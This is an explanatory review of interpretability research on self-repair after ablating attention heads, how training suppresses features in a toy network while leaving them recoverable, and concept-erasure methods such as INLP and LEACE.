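Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused backup heads, since it favors networks with replacement components. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as a general explanation by finding the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

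"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) found in its examples that replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The effect is named after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Late MLP layers, which had been lowering the score of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. After ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Attention layers played the larger part after ablations in early layers, but by layer 23 of 32 nearly all the response came from MLP layers.

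Rushing and Nanda then tested single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They measured self-repair as

self-repair = change in the right word's score − change in the head's direct contribution.

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but it varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes other components made up for more than the head's lost contribution, so the model did better without the head.

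Part of self-repair comes from the model's final normalization step rather than from other heads or neurons. Before a model computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by a smaller number and end up larger. Suppose the right word has a score of 15 and we remove a head that contributes 0.5. If the remaining contributions grow by 2%, the new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so the score falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this renormalization accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

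They traced another part of the recovery to MLP neurons that lower the correct word's score in response to the head and lower it less when the head is removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer often made up for at least a tenth of one head's contribution. But different neurons responded on different prompts. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

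Rushing and Nanda also suggest why backup heads might exist. Several heads may be able to do the same job, and the first to do it may write a signal that the job is done. If an experimenter removes that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job. In support of this, they found that the backup name movers sometimes move names in ordinary text even without ablation. The backups also began to do so when the researchers fed them the stream that the main name movers normally read. On this view, the backups are useful in an intact model and don't exist just to replace failed heads, which a model would hardly ever need to do. The hypothesis doesn't fit every head, though, since some that perform very basic operations don't seem to have replacements.

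### Finding backups by removing heads twice

Gong and colleagues developed a way to search for backups, called conditional co-ablation. The researcher starts with a set of components S that is known to matter, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method computes

score(u) = effect of removing u when S is gone − effect of removing u when S is present.

The effect is the average over prompts of Σ p(v − v̄)², where v is the change in a token's score, p is the token's probability in the intact model, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Subtracting v̄ removes any shift that is the same for all tokens, since such a shift would not change their probabilities. A head that is equally important in both conditions gets a score of zero, even if it is very important in each.

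The comparison is necessary because a fully dormant backup can look irrelevant in the intact model. Suppose the output is

q + (1 − q)b,

where q is 1 while the main path works and 0 once we remove it, and b is 1 while the backup is present and 0 once we remove it. When q = 1, the output is 1 whatever b is. Removing the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to b is zero. When q = 0, the output equals b, so removing the backup lowers it from 1 to 0. A head with no function at all could have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model, so no score based on those three measurements could tell it apart from the backup.

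Gong and colleagues tested whether their score ranks the eight known backups above the other 133 heads:

| How the heads are ranked | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Increase in effect (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |
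| Same increase, with other heads removed instead of the name movers | about 0.40 |

For the last row, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 most similar to the name movers in depth, in how much damage their removal caused, and in how far it shifted the output. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, so the high score cannot come simply from disturbing the model. Renormalization doesn't explain the score either, because holding the normalization fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983.

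Although the ranking scored 0.941, only four of its top eight heads were known backups. Some of the others may be backups that earlier work missed. Some tests of the intact model could also detect the backups. Ranking heads by how closely their activity followed that of the name movers gave an AUROC of 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attended to the right name gave 0.96. The argument about dormant backups covers only scores that consider each head by itself, and these real backups were not fully dormant.

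To check that the backups' response preserves the answer, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the eight backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57. Doing the same to the top eight heads in the researchers' own ranking lowered it by 0.90, compared with an average of 0.27 for eight random heads. These losses are strong evidence that other heads respond to the removal, because holding heads at their normal outputs would have no effect if they were copies that had the same output before and after it.

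The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Across 12 tests with four types of heads, the score agreed with a direct measure of repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, removing the heads chosen using the score always did more damage than removing random ones, but in three of the eight, removing the next strongest heads of the same type did even more damage.

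When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of 25%, the average damage from also removing a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. These increases are almost equal, so the backups became more important gradually rather than suddenly switching on when the name movers failed.

### Counterweights and the size of the dose

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that a gradual response of this kind explains self-repair in general. In this account, some components always oppose the ablated one, and removing it lifts that opposition without changing any component's role.

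They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. Instead of deleting the core, they set its activation to

(a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2,

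where a is its normal activation on the statement, a′ is its activation on the partner statement, and λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the core behaves normally. At λ = 0 it is halfway between the two statements and no longer distinguishes them, and at λ = −1 it takes the value for the opposite statement.

Ordinary ablations also correspond to doses, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives 3 + 2λ = 0, or λ = −1.5, which pushes the neuron past its value on the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives 3 − 2λ = 0, or λ = 1.5, which exaggerates its normal state. This could explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda found. Replacing an activation with its average also gives uneven doses. In GPT-2 small, this put the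 dose for one name mover outside the range from −1 to 1 on 40% of prompt pairs, and for another on 8%.

Ahmad and colleagues then measured how 81 units in later layers responded. Some were neurons, and others were fixed directions written by heads or MLP blocks. For each dose, they calculated E, the amount by which the verdict margin falls if the unit takes its value from the partner statement. A positive E means that the unit supports the right verdict, and a negative one means that it opposes it. They fitted

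E = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core's signal and γ is how strongly the unit responds to that signal. They call a unit with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

For example, one neuron in Gemma-2-9B has γ = −0.73 and, on true statements, an "own" value of −0.33. The line gives a contribution of −1.06 in the intact model, −0.33 when the core carries no signal, and 0.40 when the core is fully reversed. Removing the core's signal therefore restores 0.73 of the margin, because the neuron then pushes less against the correct verdict.

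Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero; 52 of these were counterweights and 16 were relays. Straight lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 fairly well, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. A slightly curved line predicted them better, so the straight line is an approximation. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a component stays inactive until the core's signal falls below some level.

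The connection also seems to exist before any ablation. Units whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output vector tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. But this alignment doesn't predict whether a unit will be a counterweight or a relay.

These results come from only one task, with the verdict read at a single token. The researchers chose units whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold for other units. The line holds only for doses between −1 and 1, and larger doses produce a smaller response than it predicts. Deleting a component can easily amount to a dose outside that range.

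### Whether backups are counterweights

Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on the name-moving heads in GPT-2 small, varying the signal from two of them and measuring ten heads in later layers. Seven of the ten responded linearly, all with negative slopes, and five of these were heads they list as backups. They conclude that the reported backup behavior is the release of a connection that was already active.

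A head can have a negative slope without opposing the answer, though. A head with an "own" value of 0.5 and γ = −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model and 0.5 once the signal is gone, as we would expect from a dormant backup. The formula q + (1 − q)b also gives a negative slope without opposition. Removing the backup lowers its value by 1 − q, which is linear in q, even though the backup takes over completely when q is 0. The two accounts differ in whether E is negative in the intact model, which can't be determined from the slope alone.

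In GPT-2 small, both a second computation of the answer and a release of opposition seem to occur. Before Gong and colleagues removed anything, the eight backups together contributed +0.57 to the margin, so as a group they weren't directly opposing the right name. Their rise to 1.68 after the removal looks like a second computation. The steepest slope that Ahmad and colleagues found, −0.89, belongs to a negative name mover and is seven times as large as the next. The natural reading for that head is a release of opposition.

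The two accounts are therefore compatible on most points. Both are consistent with a gradual response through connections that existed before the ablation. They conflict only if the counterweight account claims that all self-repair comes from the release of opposition, and the backups' direct contributions are evidence against that claim.

The experiments also disturb the model in different ways. Gong and colleagues report that the direct contribution of one backup, head 6 in layer 10, rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed all three name movers. For the same head, Ahmad and colleagues measured a slope of −0.012, which they could not distinguish from zero. The results may differ because Ahmad and colleagues' method leaves the name movers active and changes which name they write. If name movers also signal that the task is done, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, a name mover that writes the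 wrong name might still keep a backup from acting.

### Why repair may weaken in larger models

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated these responses in six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. Using the same kind of name-moving prompts, they weakened or removed heads that retrieve the right name until the direct loss was about 0.8 in every model. They then measured how much of that loss the rest of the model recovered. In the table, "less suppression" refers to two heads per model that lower the score of a name the model is about to repeat.

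| Parameters | Direct loss | Less suppression | Other heads | MLP layers | Renormalization | Fall in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.17 | −0.01 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.11 | −0.09 | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.56 |
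| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The three smaller models restored slightly more than they had lost, so their margins rose. The three larger ones restored between a third and a half of what they had lost. The pattern is more like a drop between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than a steady decline, but there was only one trained model of each size, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

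The smaller models also recovered in different ways. The model with 410 million parameters recovered mainly through reduced suppression, while those with 1 and 1.4 billion recovered almost entirely through other heads. These figures are net changes, so the column for other heads could include some that opposed the answer less. Even so, a single explanation of self-repair would have to account for very different recoveries in models of similar size trained on the same data.

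Gupta and colleagues suggest that larger models have less suppression for an ablation to remove. The two suppressing heads lower the margin by about 1.1 in the intact model with 410 million parameters, but by only 0.2 in the largest model. The four smaller models also favor the right name more strongly partway through their layers than at the output, so later suppression may correct an overshoot. The overshoot and the suppression grew together at some stages of training, but that does not show that one caused the other.

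Backup heads still matter in the largest model, even though the net response of its other heads was only 0.07. Holding the 34 most responsive heads at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.30. The net response may be small because some heads helped while others made the loss worse.

Compressing the weights of the retrieval heads to 4-bit numbers gave a similar result. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest Pythia model to 91% in the largest, and from 41% to 98% in the OPT family. But size isn't the only factor, since the 7-billion-parameter model that McGrath and colleagues studied still restored about 70% of the loss at its middle layers. They removed whole attention layers and tested factual recall, so the amount of repair may depend as much on the task and the ablation as on model size.

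## How a network can stop reporting a feature and still hold it

Unlike ablation, training changes a model's weights, and it can suppress a feature in several ways that look the same at the output. Samanta and colleagues studied these ways in a network small enough for them to know exactly what each feature adds to the activations.

### The network and the suppression loss

Each input is a list f of 16 feature values. A feature is present with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and then has a random strength between 0.2 and 1. The network computes

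h = Wf and f̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

where h contains only four numbers. The encoder W holds the 16 feature directions. The decoder U has a separate row of four weights for each output, and b has one bias, or offset, for each output. Unlike the tied networks of Elhage and colleagues, this one can read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it.

In the main experiments, the researchers gave features A and B exactly opposite directions of length 0.2 and kept the encoder fixed. If w is B's direction, then A at strength s and B at strength t together add (t − s)w to h, much like the earlier code h = f₁ − f₂. Networks sometimes learn this arrangement in training. Among 1,200 networks with trainable encoders, A and B ended up nearly opposite in 5% of those where the two occurred independently and in 48% of those where they never occurred together. Preventing A and B from occurring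 together also made each slightly rarer, which may explain part of the difference.

Once a network could reconstruct its inputs, the researchers trained it further to minimize the average of

(1/16) Σ (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)² + y²

where y is the network's output for B. The sum still rewards accurate reconstruction of every feature, including B. The added term penalizes any output for B and has 16 times the weight of B's own reconstruction error. For an input with B at strength t, the terms that involve y are (t − y)²/16 + y², which is smallest at y = t/17. The best solution is therefore B's best original output divided by 17. Dividing every output by the same number doesn't change how they rank the inputs, so this loss favors a faint B over an absent one.

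The trained networks did not reach that solution. In a group of 30, B's output became almost always exactly 0, and its AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.504. Such a network can get stuck because, when the ReLU gives 0 on every input, a small change in B's weights has no effect on the loss, so there is no gradient to follow.

The average error on the other 15 outputs stayed at 0.0228, because with a fixed encoder each output depends only on its own weights and bias. But removing B's direction from h more than doubled the error on A, which shares that direction.

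### Restoring one number

Consider an input that contains only B, at strength t. B's score before the ReLU is

z = qt + b

where b is now B's own bias and q, the gain, is the dot product of B's decoder row with its direction w. An input with only A at the same strength gives −qt + b. The gain was positive after suppression in all 100 networks that the researchers trained with opposite directions, so B still raised its own score. The bias had simply become negative enough to keep the score below 0.

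The table shows an example with a gain of 1, features at strength 0.6, and a bias that suppression has lowered from −0.1 to −1.

| Input | Score after suppression | Output after suppression | Output with the old bias | Absolute value of the suppressed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Neither | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A only | −1.6 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |

The recovery mentioned earlier came from restoring a single number, B's old bias. This raised the average AUROC across the 100 networks from 0.505 to 0.815, and the networks then detected 35.5% of B inputs at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

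The detection rate is low partly because 16 features share four numbers. A version of the network with a different output function detected only 30% of B inputs at this false alarm rate even before suppression. The rate also varied between networks, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

The network reads B from h using four weights and a bias. In the group of 30, restoring only the bias brought the AUROC to 0.820, restoring only the weights brought it to 0.557, and restoring both returned it to 0.853. The full recovery was inevitable because the encoder was fixed and h had not changed, so it does not show that networks tend to preserve suppressed features. The informative result is how much of the loss came from the bias.

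When the researchers repeated the suppression but trained only the biases, the output detected less than 1% of B inputs. It still detected 21% when they trained only the weights, so B is easier to suppress through the biases.

Restoring the bias works less well when several features are present. In the 100 networks, the restored output distinguished inputs with only B from inputs with only A with an AUROC of 0.946. When unrelated features could also be present, the AUROC for detecting B fell to 0.840. When A and B were both present, the output was barely better than always reporting 0. No decoder could be right on all such inputs, because A at strength 0.3 adds the same vector to h as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3.

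The recovery does not depend on A and B sharing an axis. The researchers tried 15 angles between A and B, from opposite directions to right angles, and restoring the bias gave an average AUROC between 0.810 and 0.817 at every angle.

### A larger output without a recovered feature

If the ReLU hides negative scores, another possible repair is to replace it with the absolute value. On inputs that contained B, this lowered the average squared error from 0.397 to 0.229, almost as much as restoring the bias did (0.223). Someone who tested only those inputs would conclude that the two changes recovered B about equally well.

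On inputs without B, however, the average squared error was 0.912 with the absolute value and 0.0014 with the restored bias. All 100 networks gave every input containing only A a higher B output than every input containing only B. This happens because, as the example in the table shows, A pushes the score further below 0 than B does, so the score's absolute value is larger for A. Even an input with no features produced an average B output of 0.766.

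On ordinary mixed inputs, the absolute value had an AUROC of 0.159. This is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the output still carries information about B but ranks the inputs backwards. If the suppressed scores are all negative, taking absolute values reverses their order, so the suppressed scores would have an AUROC of about 1 − 0.159 = 0.841. They already contained the information, but a larger B output was not evidence that the network could detect B again.

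The same problem limits a test that Samanta and colleagues ran on a tiny transformer. They trained it to avoid a token B and then raised B's output bias, which increased B's average probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Raising a token's output bias always raises its probability, on any input, so the researchers do not treat the increase as evidence of recovery.

### Where restoring the bias stops working

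Samanta and colleagues repeated the experiment on 30 networks of each of several other designs. The table gives B's average AUROC.

| Network | Before suppression | After suppression | Bias restored | Bias and output weights restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 0.853 | 0.504 | 0.820 | 0.853 |
| Encoder learned first, then fixed | 0.795 | 0.540 | 0.658 | 0.795 |
| Extra ReLU layer before the outputs | 0.787 | 0.509 | 0.538 | 0.688 |
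| GELU output | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.851 | 0.853 |

In the networks that had learned their own encoders, changes to the weights mattered more. Restoring B's output weights alone gave an AUROC of 0.705, and restoring the bias alone gave 0.658. The researchers included every network in this group, even those that had detected B poorly from the start.

An extra layer made the bias almost useless. The encoder was still fixed, but suppression could also change the layer between h and the outputs. Restoring B's output weights and bias could not undo those changes, so the AUROC reached only 0.688.

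The smooth version described earlier used GELU, which resembles ReLU but lets small negative values through instead of setting them all to 0. In that version, B's output shrank to about a twentieth of its size, close to the seventeenth that the loss favors. There was no lost ranking to recover, so restoring the bias made the output larger without improving the ranking.

Restoring the bias failed completely when the encoder learned at the same rate as the decoder during suppression, giving an AUROC of 0.501, about chance. Slower encoder learning did less damage. At a hundredth of the decoder's rate, B's direction kept a length of 0.162 and a linear probe on h scored 0.806. At a tenth of the decoder's rate, the length fell to 0.013 and the probe scored 0.528.

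### Training the other outputs shrinks B

The researchers tested whether the penalty on B's output causes B's direction to shrink. They took the 30 networks in which they had suppressed B with a fixed encoder, made the encoder trainable, and continued training in three ways. The first trained only the 15 other outputs. The second did the same but set B to 0 in every training input. The third trained only B's output, using its reconstruction error and its penalty.

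| Further training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
| Other outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| Other outputs, with B set to 0 | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| Only B's output | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

Training the other outputs shrank B's direction by a factor of 80, even though B's output contributed nothing to the loss. This happened only when B appeared in the inputs, because if B is always 0, its direction has no effect on h and receives no gradient. The penalty did little, probably because B's output was already stuck near 0.

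The linear probe's score also fell, from 0.867 to 0.702, when B was absent from the training inputs, although B's direction had not changed. The directions of the other features had moved, which changed the background against which the probe had to detect B. The tree probe was almost unaffected. A drop in the linear score therefore does not by itself show that a feature's own contribution has shrunk.

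### The cost of an unused feature

B shrinks because it interferes with the other outputs and no longer does anything useful in return. Suppose one of those outputs would have an error e if B always had its average value. Let ξ be the difference between B's actual value and its average, and let c be how strongly B affects this output. The error is then e + cξ, and its average square is

average of e² + 2c × (average of eξ) + c²σ²

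where σ² is the variance of B. If B is independent of the other features, ξ tells us nothing about e and averages 0, so the middle term vanishes. What remains is an extra cost of c²σ², whether B pushes the output up or down.

For an output i with decoder row uᵢ, c is the dot product uᵢ · w. If we ignore the ReLU, the total extra loss over the 15 other outputs is

(σ²/16) Σ (uᵢ · w)².

This is 0 only if none of those outputs responds to B. Gradient descent shrinks w along every direction that affects them, at a rate proportional to how much is left, so B's contribution decays exponentially and becomes very small without reaching exactly 0. Any part of w at right angles to all the decoder rows adds nothing to the loss and does not shrink. Fifteen rows in four dimensions normally leave no such direction, but a much wider layer could have one.

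Elhage and colleagues had described the loss of their toy networks as a balance between the benefit of representing a feature and the interference it causes. Suppression removes most of the benefit of representing B but leaves the interference. B's direction grew to an average length of 0.34 when Samanta and colleagues made the encoder trainable without penalizing B, though results varied widely between networks.

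The interference doesn't have to be large. On ordinary inputs, the average error of the other outputs was 0.0152 after training with B present and 0.0162 after training with B set to 0. This suggests B's interference added only about 6% to their error.

The calculation assumes that only w changes. With ReLU outputs, it also assumes that B never changes which outputs are above 0. In the experiment, all the weights changed together, and B could switch outputs on and off. Samanta and colleagues therefore use the theorem to explain the shrinkage, and their evidence that the shrinkage happens comes from comparing the three kinds of training.

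The independence assumption often fails for language. If B is correlated with the error e, the middle term is not zero, and setting c to −(average of eξ)/σ² lowers the loss by (average of eξ)²/σ². Training the other outputs would then preserve part of B. Prieto and colleagues found this kind of helpful interference between words that often occur together. For example, a model that has learned not to mention Christmas might keep its Christmas feature because it helps to detect December.

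### What remains after B has shrunk

After the other outputs had shrunk B's direction, the tree probe still scored 0.718 on clean inputs, while the linear probe was close to chance. B's contribution was small, but h was computed from the input without random noise, so a flexible decoder could still detect traces of it. The researchers trained the tree probe on only 4,096 inputs, with settings chosen in advance, so a better decoder might have found more.

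The noise in the table, a tenth as large as the original activations, lowered this score to 0.506. Before B shrank, the same noise had barely affected the tree probe. The researchers do not present this noise level as typical of real networks.

More of B survived in the networks that had learned their own encoders. After suppression, the tree probe's score in these networks fell from 0.904 to 0.777 on clean inputs and from 0.753 to 0.585 with noise.

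### From the small network to a language model

Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models suppress features in the same way. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their own toy networks that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In the small network, B is a known input with its own output. A feature in a language model has no output of its own and may depend on many other features, and researchers must estimate its direction.

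A language model may have no bias to restore. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a family of open language models with no bias terms, while *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) keeps them in every linear layer because removing them made its models worse. A language model also converts its final scores into probabilities without first setting negative ones to 0, so a suppressed token can keep its ranking across inputs, as B did in the GELU network.

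Thresholds do matter inside MLP blocks, where Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) found something similar to the hidden score. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they trained GPT-2 medium to produce less toxic text using DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. The neurons that promote toxic words hardly changed, but small changes across earlier layers shifted the residual stream so that it activated those neurons less. Multiplying the input weights of seven of these neurons by ten raised the toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, about the same as before DPO (0.453).

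The seven neurons could still produce toxic text, but the experiment measured toxicity only on prompts chosen to provoke it. As the absolute-value test showed, we also need to know what happens on other inputs. After the change, the model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before, which is some evidence that it had not become toxic everywhere.

Later work found that these neurons play a smaller part than this suggests. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) set the most toxic neurons in four language models to their post-DPO activations and left the rest of each model unchanged. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons, some increasing toxicity and others reducing it, so no single number in these models corresponds to B's bias.

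Further training may also make suppressed answers easier to recover in a language model. Xu, Yue and colleagues argue in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) that small changes near a model's output can ruin its test scores while its internal features stay intact. Yang, Kim and colleagues found in *Erase or Hide?* (2025) that training on unrelated instructions brought back some of the answers that models had unlearned. In the small network, training the other outputs made B harder to recover, but B's output weights and bias were frozen, so this training could not undo the suppression. In a language model, the weights that suppress an answer also serve other purposes, and further training can change them.

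## Erasing a feature's direction and what remains readable

In concept erasure, researchers remove a feature from a model's activations, for example to stop a classifier from using a person's gender or to test whether a language model relies on a concept. They use labeled examples to estimate what to remove, edit the activations, and then check whether a newly trained decoder can still read the concept.

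Shrinking a feature does not erase it. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) points out that a filter that only shrinks some directions can be inverted, so a new linear decoder with larger weights can produce the same scores as before.

### Removing one probe direction after another

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe for a concept, then removes the component of every activation vector that lies along the probe's weights, so that the probe can no longer detect the concept. It then trains a new probe on what remains, repeating the process until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common answer. If the concept has several values, the probe has a weight vector for each, so one round can remove several directions.

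Ravfogel and colleagues first tried this on GloVe, an older set of word vectors. A linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female ones, but after 35 rounds of erasure its accuracy was 49.3%. They used 300 classifiers to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. They concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions.

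In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP to grammatical properties in BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. They then measured how well the model could still predict words visible in its input. Before INLP, its accuracy was 94%.

| Property | Rounds | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
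| Grammatical relation | 18 | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Detailed part of speech | 13 | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Broad part of speech | 22 | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of name | 7 | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 18 | 36 | 94% | 94% |

The random control matters most in the first row, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions ruins the model. We can therefore learn little about grammatical relations from most of that damage. In the last row, a probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy before erasure, but erasing this information did not harm the model.

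Counts for newer models vary widely. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) removed 18 to 36 directions for traits such as using emoji or refusing requests, in one layer of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. *Reason to Rote* (2025) needed no more than three rounds, but it stopped once the probe's accuracy fell below 10%. These counts are hard to compare because they depend on the stopping rule and the number of values a concept can take.

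### Why the number of rounds does not count copies

*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why 35 rounds of INLP are not evidence of 35 copies. Suppose a concept is present when a number s is positive, and n is an unrelated number. Both follow a standard normal distribution. If the activations are (s, n), the first probe reads s, and removing its direction leaves only n, so INLP stops after one round.

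Now suppose the activations are (s + n, n). They contain the same information, but the best probe subtracts the second activation from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). Removing that direction leaves only the sum of the two activations, s + 2n, which still predicts the sign of s correctly 65% of the time. INLP therefore needs a second round, which removes everything left, including n.

The extra round is necessary because INLP removes the direction the probe uses to predict s, not the direction that s adds to the activations. Removing the direction that s adds, (1, 0), would have erased s in one step. In simulations with a limited number of examples, Jin and colleagues found that INLP stopped after one round in all 20 runs on the unmixed activations and took at least two rounds in every run on the mixed activations.

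The number of INLP rounds can also undercount a feature's copies. If two activations both carry s, with independent noise of the same size, the best probe adds them. Removing its direction leaves only the difference between their noise terms, so INLP stops after one round even though there were two copies. Many rounds show that linear information survived the earlier projections, but not how the network stores it.

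Removing so many directions also makes it hard to tell what caused a change in the model's behavior. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that random projections hurt the main task more than INLP did in two of three cases. They did not hurt it more than mean projection or LEACE, which are more precise methods.

### Making the class averages equal

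Those methods rely on a simple condition. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved that no linear predictor of a concept can beat a constant guess if and only if the average activation vector is the same for every value of the concept. A predictor beats a constant guess if it has a lower average loss under some convex loss function, such as the cross-entropy loss used to train language models.

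Equal class averages are enough because, for a linear predictor and a convex loss, replacing each input's activations with the average for its class never raises the average loss. If the class averages are equal, every input then has the same activations, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible. For a yes-or-no concept, let δ be the difference between the two class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how the activations vary together. The edit is

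r(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ].

The fraction estimates how much of δ to subtract from this input. In the example with (s + n, n), δ points along (1, 0), and the formula subtracts (s, 0), which leaves (n, n). An ordinary projection that deletes the first activation would also erase s, leaving (0, n), but the average squared change would be twice as large.

For a concept with more than two values, the formula becomes

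r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ).

W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If the concept has k values, the average activations for those values differ along at most k − 1 directions, so LEACE never needs to remove more than k − 1.

Belrose and colleagues compared the two methods on 18 parts of speech in BERT. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, while LEACE removed 17. After INLP, a linear classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag. The choice of method also changed where BERT appeared to use part-of-speech information, since INLP did the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11.

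An earlier method, R-LACE, introduced in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), reaches a similar result. It alternates between training a linear predictor to detect the concept and training a projection, which may remove only k directions, to prevent that detection. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used R-LACE to erase the direction that indicates whether a model's answer is correct. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, this lowered the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.479, while 32 rounds of INLP left it at 0.73.

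LEACE's guarantee has limits even for linear decoders. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that researchers estimate the averages from a sample, so the guarantee need not hold exactly on new inputs, and that the AUROC can differ from 0.5 even when the averages are equal. Suppose a linear score is always 0 for French texts, while for other texts it is −1 nine times out of ten and 9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, but a French text scores higher than a non-French text 90% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.9.

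The concept may also remain readable within part of the data. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a probe might fail to detect gender across all biographies but still detect it within nurses' biographies alone.

### What nonlinear decoders can still read

Two groups of inputs can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose a layer has two activations, h₁ and h₂, that each average 0 for both French texts and other texts. They are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3 for French texts and 1 for others. LEACE changes nothing because δ is already zero, and every weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ has an AUROC of 0.5. But French texts tend to lie farther from the origin, so the squared distance h₁² + h₂² has an AUROC of 0.9.

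After INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy on the GloVe vectors to 49.3%, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A nonlinear support vector machine did no better than chance on the same vectors.

One response is to apply a fixed nonlinear transformation, defined by a kernel, and erase the concept linearly in the transformed space. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) uses this approach, fitting the eraser against an adversary that tries to predict the concept. This only protects against decoders that are linear in that space, and Belrose and colleagues note that erasers fitted with one kernel do not work well against decoders that use other kernels.

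Better erasure methods appeared in 2026. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) first tested five earlier methods, most of them nonlinear, by trying to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies and race from its representations of tweets. Even after the best of these methods, nonlinear probes could still predict the attribute with accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

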